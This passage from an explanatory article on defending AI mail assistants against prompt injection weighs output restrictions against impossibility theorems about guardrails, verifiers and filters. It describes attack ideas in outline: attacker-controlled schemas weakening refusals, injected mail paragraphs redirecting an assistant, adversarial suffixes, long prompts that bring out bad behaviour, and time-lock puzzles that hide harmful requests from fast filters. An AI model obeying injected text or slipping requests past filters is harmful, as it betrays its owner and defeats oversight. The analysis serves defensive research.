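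Translating a rule into formal language can also change it. Kamath and colleagues describe a retail policy under which refunds must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. Their formal version accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". As printed, it doesn't check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, so the refund tool would have to. Anand and colleagues use several language models to translate manuals and test the result on example sequences, but they say this doesn't prove the translation correct.

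Whoever writes the schema must also be trustworthy. Researchers have found that an attacker who controls the schema can weaken a model's refusals (*Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, 2026). Developers should therefore protect schemas as carefully as program code and review any that come with another company's tools.

### How small can the output set be?

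Allowing an assistant fewer possible outputs makes it easier to secure but limits what it can do. The table compares five tasks, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an attacker who can see the output.

| Task | Possible outputs | Most that one output can reveal | Can people review every output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a message is an invoice | 2 | 1 bit | Yes |
| Route a message to one of 12 departments | 12 | 3.6 bits | Yes |
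| Send one of 20 templates to one of 50 contacts | 1,000 | 10 bits | Yes, in about a day |
| Offer one of 50 contacts a half-hour slot in the next 20 eight-hour working days | 16,000 | 14 bits | Only by checking a rule |
| Draft or summarise in 200 tokens | 10^1000 | 3,322 bits | No |

Classification and routing can be very secure if the developer also processes each message separately. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that looks for invoices by running a separate model on each file, with each model able to answer only yes or no. An attacker who submits a malicious file can only get that file marked as an invoice, which a genuine invoice would also have achieved. If one model read all the files together, the malicious file could also change the answers for the others.

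They also consider agents that choose from a fixed set of actions and never read the results. Outside data cannot inject instructions into such an agent. But for an assistant that searches a user's files, this design leaves most of the work to the predefined commands and loses most of the benefit of a language model. The mail assistant cannot use the design in this form, because it has to read mail.

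Templates with gaps are a compromise. A reply such as "I can meet you on [date] at [time]" is useful, and the developer can restrict the gaps to working hours. Each gap multiplies the number of possible messages, but one simple rule can still cover them all. Such a rule no longer works once a gap accepts free text, because even a short "reason" field could contain an instruction to Ben.

The owner can approve each message the assistant drafts before the assistant sends it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this fairly easy on a desktop computer but much more burdensome over a voice interface. Approval would catch many wrong recipients and altered texts, though a tired owner may approve messages without reading them closely.

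Summaries are harder to restrict, because their purpose is to tell the owner something new. A mask that allowed only sentences copied from the incoming mail would keep the model from inventing anything. But the attacker wrote some of those sentences, so the summary could still repeat the false notice about the outside auditor word for word.

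## Do impossibility theorems rule out a guarantee for natural language?

None of the three methods guarantees an honest summary, and some researchers argue that no method ever will. In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026), there is always a prompt that makes an AI ignore its rules.

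Taken literally, that would contradict the contact-list proof, which holds for every text a message can contain. The word "impossible" can stand for three different claims:

- No method decides every case correctly.
- No useful method is safe in every case.
- Nobody can prove any particular system safe.

These claims are independent enough that evidence for one may be only weak evidence for the others. For example, a customs officer who turns back every parcel he can't identify will reject some harmless ones, so he doesn't decide every case correctly. But he lets no contraband through, and most of the post still arrives.

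### Gödel's theorem and guardrails

The proof that NIST announced is by one of its own scientists, Vassilev (2025), whose *Robust AI Security and Alignment* adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Gödel showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. Chaitin's version gives specific examples of true statements that the rules can't prove, which concern the length of computer programs. A short program can print a million zeros, but most strings of a million digits need a program about as long as the string itself.

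Vassilev considers a checker, which accepts a statement only when it receives a valid proof of it, and a policy that blocks infinitely many prompts. The argument has four steps:

1. Choose a number n. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one string. Some blocked prompt x is therefore not among their outputs, and for this x the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits" is true.
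2. Suppose the checker could accept a proof of such a statement. Write a search program that goes through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
3. This search program is short. It has to contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, and the rest of its code is fixed. If n is a million and the fixed part takes 10,000 bits, the whole program has about 10,020.
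4. A program of 10,020 bits has now printed a prompt that, according to the accepted proof, no program of up to a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker never accepts such a proof.

The reasoning is sound, but it is about the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, which a guardrail does not have to determine. To block "Please give me instructions for making a bomb", Vassilev's example of a bad prompt, a guardrail has to establish that the prompt breaks the policy. Before the proof, Vassilev mentions "x is an adversarial prompt that Π deems unacceptable", where Π is the policy, as a statement the checker might verify, but the proof uses the statement about program length instead.

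The prompts in the proof are also ones the policy already blocks. The search program has to go through them one by one, so it needs a way to recognise them. Vassilev nevertheless concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy and make the system release harmful information.

A filter that blocks every prompt shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem. The filter blocks infinitely many prompts, so all four steps of the proof apply to it, and the checker can't establish the program length of some blocked prompts. The theorem is true of this filter even though no prompt gets past it.

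Vassilev defines alignment as processing the acceptable prompts and blocking the others, so he could reply that such a filter isn't aligned. But a less extreme filter does meet his definition. Suppose a museum's policy allows 1,000 listed questions about opening hours and exhibits and forbids everything else. A program that compares each prompt with the list enforces this policy perfectly, and the four steps still apply.

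A second version of the theorem covers real systems, which limit the length of prompts. In one of the two cases of the proof, short programs can print all the blocked prompts, so the statement about program length is false. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker doesn't accept the statement, but a checker is supposed to reject false statements. The length limit also makes the number of prompts finite, so a complete table of verdicts exists in principle. Vassilev rightly points out that nobody could test every prompt, but that is a limit on resources rather than on what rules can prove.

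Vassilev published the paper in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, a peer-reviewed magazine, in May 2026, and no published criticism of the proof seems to have appeared since. But the objection above doesn't depend on disputed mathematics. Readers can check it by comparing the statement in the proof with the one a guardrail needs.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) also builds on Chaitin, and states that no fixed verifier can certify every policy-compliant case above a certain complexity. This claim is more modest, because a verifier may reject a compliant case it fails to certify without causing harm.

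Vassilev's practical argument is stronger than the theorem. Guardrails have to interpret language, which is ambiguous. "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. Attackers can also hide a request in a poem, a role-play or a picture made of keyboard characters. He recommends continually searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails against them, and planning for quick recovery when one succeeds. This advice is sensible for any system that relies on judging what a prompt means, and it doesn't depend on Gödel's work.

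### Why no rulebook clears every safe program

Computer scientists have proved that no method can always decide certain questions. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved that no method solves it. Suppose a program D did. Someone could then write a program G that receives a program's code and uses D to predict whether that program stops when given its own code. G loops forever if D predicts that the program stops, and stops otherwise. When G receives its own code, D's prediction is therefore wrong.

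Rice's theorem extends this to nearly every question about what programs do. If some programs have a behavioural property and others don't, no method can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property. "Never sends mail to a stranger" is one such property.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, examines which half of the decision is impossible. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook of permitted programs and one of forbidden programs, and every entry needs a certificate that a machine can check in finite time. The answer depends on the rule:

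| Rule for the program | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can certificates cover every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

When an action is forbidden, the gatekeeper can catch every violation by running the program and waiting. If the program performs the action at step 5,000, the number 5,000 is the certificate of the violation, and anyone can check it by running the program for that many steps.

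Clearing every safe program is impossible. For any program M, one can write a new program that runs M and, if M stops, sends the owner's contract to a stranger. The new program is safe exactly when M never stops. If the rulebook had a certificate for every safe program, one could run M while searching for the new program's certificate. Eventually either M would stop or the search would find the certificate, which would solve the halting problem.

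The difficulty can appear in very short programs. A program could check each even number from 4 upwards and send the contract to a stranger if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. It is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved the conjecture, so no gatekeeper can currently certify the program.

When a rule protects a secret, even violations can't always be confirmed. If a program has published a number for one value of the secret and nothing yet for the other, it may be leaking the secret or just running slowly. The duty to answer has the same problem as the rule that Ben eventually gets his agenda, and a reply to today's request doesn't show that tomorrow's will be answered. Pérez-Acle proves that certificates can cover all programs in a category only if a finite record of visible behaviour is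 enough to decide each case. He therefore advises rule writers to require visible actions, such as publishing a signed statement before the program acts.

However long a correct rulebook is, there is a safe program it cannot certify. If the code that checks the rulebook's certificates has n bits, one such program has about n bits. This program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A correct rulebook cannot contain that certificate, so the program searches forever and never performs the action.

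### What a time limit changes

Real systems stop a program after some number of steps, T. The gatekeeper then only needs to determine whether the program performs the forbidden action within T steps, and it can always do this by running the program for T steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the program can do no damage.

No gatekeeper can read a program's code and always decide correctly in far fewer than T steps. Suppose T is a million and a gatekeeper needs only 1,000 steps for each verdict. An attacker writes a program that runs the gatekeeper on the program's own code, then performs the forbidden action if the verdict is "permitted" and does nothing if it is "forbidden". After running the gatekeeper, the program has about 999,000 steps left, which is enough to make either verdict wrong. A gatekeeper that is never wrong must therefore take about T steps on some programs, up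 to a factor that depends on how efficiently one program can run another.

Pérez-Acle built such programs against eight gatekeepers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the gatekeeper that ran the program for the whole limit was always right. One that ran it for half the limit was wrong every time, and so was one that searched the code for the forbidden operation.

Ordinary programs are much easier to test. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, a test of eight steps missed 30.2% and a test of 32 steps missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. So the hard cases are rare unless somebody writes them on purpose, which an attacker may do, for example by hijacking the model that writes the programs.

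### What a gatekeeper can still admit

The gatekeeper doesn't have to decide every case. Let P be all the permitted programs and O the ones that it must admit for the system to be useful. It needs a set A such that

O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

and a method that always determines whether a program is in A. The gatekeeper then admits everything it has to and nothing forbidden. It may turn away other safe programs.

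Suppose the mail assistant has to run plans that read a message, summarise it and send the summary to a contact the owner has named. A gatekeeper could admit only plans with at most ten such steps and no loops. It can check both limits by reading the plan. It would reject many harmless plans, including the Goldbach program if the conjecture is true, but the owner has little use for that program. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel, likewise admits only programs it can prove safe.

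The theorem doesn't affect monitors such as the one that enforces the contact-list rule, because a monitor doesn't have to predict what a program will do.

The halting problem also does not prevent proofs about a language model itself. A model that writes at most 300 tokens always stops, and running it once shows how it responds to one message with one set of random draws. There are finitely many messages up to any given length, so a complete check is possible in principle, though hopeless in practice. Pérez-Acle similarly notes that a computer with m bits of memory can be in only 2^m states, but a check that is always right may need about that many steps.

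### Instructions and data in one representation

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) claim that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented inside any model that processes trusted and untrusted text through the same embeddings and layers, as ordinary transformers do.

The property they want is that untrusted text may affect the model's decisions through its meaning but not through its wording or encoding. Write s for the trusted text, u and u′ for two untrusted texts with the same meaning, and C for the model's decisions about refusals, tool calls, routing and memory. The requirement is

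C(s, u) = C(s, u′).

Anna's mail may cause the assistant to send Ben the budget only if the same mail in Base64 would too. This requirement is less strict than noninterference, which would forbid the mail from having any effect. It does not fully define resistance to injection, because a model that obeys the hidden paragraph in every encoding satisfies it.

The argument begins with the origin of a text. Suppose a detector sees one of the model's internal vectors and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

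½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the two kinds of vector never overlap and 0 if they are distributed identically. At TV = 0.9, even the best detector is wrong 5% of the time. Next, Pant and colleagues note that untrusted text reaches the vectors that determine tool calls, because attention mixes it in. Finally, a meaning can have infinitely many encodings and training covers only finitely many, so good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

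The first step depends on Pant and colleagues' assumption that the later vectors, from which the model makes its decisions, overlap. Embeddings of single tokens certainly do, because "send" has the same embedding in the owner's request and in the invoice. But the later vectors also contain information about position and surrounding text, so they might not overlap.

They support the assumption with measurements on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The distance between vectors from system prompts and vectors from user messages was 0.61 at the first layer they measured, rose to 0.91 at layer 8 and fell to 0.76 at the last. However, they used a different measure of distance from the one in the theorem, and it can't establish overlap, because two sets can be close together without sharing a member. For example, even and odd numbers alternate along the number line, but anyone can tell them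 apart without error.

The proof's final step also has a gap. It infers failure on a new encoding from the fact that finite training doesn't certify the model's behaviour there. But the behaviour could be correct without being certified. For example, testing n² + n for a thousand integers n doesn't prove that it is always even, although it is.

Sharing a representation doesn't by itself make the property impossible. For example, a model can use shared embeddings and an attention step that processes the mail, but have a last layer that ignores its input and always produces the same scores. Its decisions never depend on the encoding, and anyone can prove this from the weights. Such a model is useless. But to show that no useful model can have the property, the proof would need an argument about usefulness, which it doesn't contain.

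In the paper's experiment, two models refused all five injected attacks. The replies changed in length and phrasing, but Pant and colleagues acknowledge that this does not directly violate their property. Stronger evidence comes from published attacks in which a meaningless suffix turns a refusal into compliance. These prove that the attacked models violate the property, but not that every possible model would.

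The argument does support the narrower conclusion that resisting a finite set of training attacks doesn't guarantee that a model will resist other wordings. Pant and colleagues also exempt several designs from their theorem: separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, attention that untrusted text can't enter, and policy checks outside the model. They recommend enforcing the separation between trusted and untrusted text through the system's design, which is close to what CaMeL does.

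### Prompts that bring out rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask whether training can make bad behaviour so rare that no prompt brings it out. They treat the model's distribution over texts as a mixture,

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊,

where P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ a well-behaved one, and α the weight of the bad component before the model has read anything. Training may make α tiny. As long as it isn't zero, and the two components differ enough, a sufficiently long prompt makes the whole model behave almost like P₋.

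The proof works like the updating of a detective's suspicions. The attacker writes a prompt that P₋ would be likely to produce. Each sentence is better explained by P₋ than by P₊, so each shifts the mixture towards P₋. If β is the least average shift per sentence, measured on a logarithmic scale, the odds in favour of P₋ grow by a factor of at least about e^β with each sentence. A prompt of

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

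sentences is enough to bring the model's average behaviour score, on a scale from −1 to 1, within ε of the bad component's limit.

If α is one in a billion and β is 5, the odds in favour of P₋ are about 1 to 2 after four sentences and about 70 to 1 after five. With ε = 0.01, the formula gives 5.3, so six sentences suffice. If α were one in a trillion, the attacker would need only one or two more sentences.

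Other defences also add little protection. If the system generates 1,000 replies and picks the best behaved, the attacker needs only ln(1000)/β, or 1.4, more sentences. Fixed instructions at the start of the prompt help more, because the extra text the attacker needs grows in proportion to the length of the instructions. Wolf and colleagues note that a limit on prompt length could in theory protect a well-trained model, but a six-sentence attack fits easily into an email.

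They tested the prediction on Llama 2 with 13 billion weights. Since nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, they trained a copy to behave badly and used its output as the attacking prompt. The original model began to behave like the copy after a few sentences, roughly as predicted. In another comparison, β was about five times as high after safety training as before it. This suggests that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out, though this is only a conjecture in the paper.

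The theorem requires the component P₋ to behave badly after every prompt and to remain distinguishable from P₊ however long the text becomes. Nonzero probability alone is not enough, although the theorem is often summarised as "any behaviour with nonzero probability can be triggered". For example, if a program ignores its input and insults the user in one reply out of a thousand, no prompt makes the insults more frequent. Real language models respond to context, and the experiments suggest that the mixture describes them reasonably well for traits such as agreeableness. It is less clear whether the mixture also describes a single action, such as sending one contract to one address.

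The theorem also does not apply to methods that remove a behaviour entirely. A grammar mask gives a forbidden address a probability of exactly zero, so no prompt can amplify it. Domain certification leaves a small probability but limits it for every prompt.

### Filters that are faster than the model

A developer who can't trust the model might put a filter in front of it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can block harmful prompts while accepting nearly all innocent ones. The result matters in practice because developers usually choose a separate filter for its speed.

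The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a problem that takes a fixed amount of time to solve but that its author can solve quickly. The standard puzzle is to compute

r^(2^t) mod n,

the remainder after dividing by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. Without the primes, the only known way is to square r, take the remainder, and repeat this t times in sequence. Someone who knows the primes can shorten the exponent first. For example, take n = 77 = 7 × 11, r = 2 and t = 10. Ten squarings give 16. The author of the puzzle computes (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, reduces 2^10 = 1,024 to its remainder 4 after dividing by 60, and gets 2^4 = 16 directly. With t at a billion and a 2,048-bit n, the solver needs a billion squarings and the author only a few thousand multiplications.

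An attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. A generator of innocent text normally chooses words at random, but the attacker uses the puzzle and the encrypted request to determine those choices, so the resulting prompt reads like an innocent one. The model recovers both from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one, so it must either let the attack through or block innocent prompts as well.

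Ball and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed the model in the proof for the purpose, and they don't show that any existing model would solve such a puzzle. But they point out that weaknesses that seem artificial sometimes turn out to be real. In 2016, attackers took more than 60 million dollars from an Ethereum contract through a flaw that had seemed far-fetched. Known, simpler attacks also use the same general idea, with a large model decoding a cipher that a small filter can't read.

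The theorem does not cover a filter with as much computing power as the model, though Ball and colleagues ask who would then ensure that the filter is safe. It also requires a large variety of innocent prompts, so it does not apply to the museum's list of 1,000 questions. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, as they might if someone had tampered with the model in training, even much slower filters fail.

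A second theorem concerns filters that check a model's output. For any model, there is another model and a definition of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's harmless ones. This holds even if the filter has more time than the model. The definition of harm is constructed for the proof, and counts an output as harmful if it contains a hidden puzzle with a harmful solution. Ball and colleagues suggest a more natural case, a complicated business plan that quietly excludes certain clients.

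They conclude from these results that filters outside the model cannot make it safe. This conclusion is too broad, because violations of some rules are easy to detect, and they acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to determine. For example, checking a recipient against a list of 50 contacts takes almost no time, however the model produced the address.

### Which claims do the theorems support?

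Turing's, Rice's and Pérez-Acle's theorems show that no method can decide every case when the cases are arbitrary programs with unlimited running time. For a language model with a maximum input and output length, such a method exists in principle but would take far too long to run. Ball and colleagues show that using a fast filter as a shortcut fails for at least some models.

The theorems do not rule out a useful method that is safe in every case. CaMeL, which has a proof, and domain certification, which has a bound over every prompt, both do useful work while keeping a stated property whatever the attacker writes. The theorems do show that a gatekeeper must reject some safe programs if it never admits an unsafe one, and that training that only makes a behaviour rare cannot exclude it for every prompt if Wolf and colleagues' assumptions hold.

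These results also don't rule out proving a particular system safe, because a theorem about all programs doesn't prevent a proof about one. Pérez-Acle gives the example of two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. These provably satisfy all three of his rules, even though no method can check those rules for every program.

All these counterexamples satisfy properties that have been stated exactly. "The summary of the day's mail is honest" is not yet such a property, so a prover cannot prove it, but no theorem here shows that it is unattainable. If researchers found an exact definition, a checker could be allowed to reject some honest summaries in order to exclude every dishonest one. The five results leave open whether enough honest summaries would remain for the assistant to be useful.
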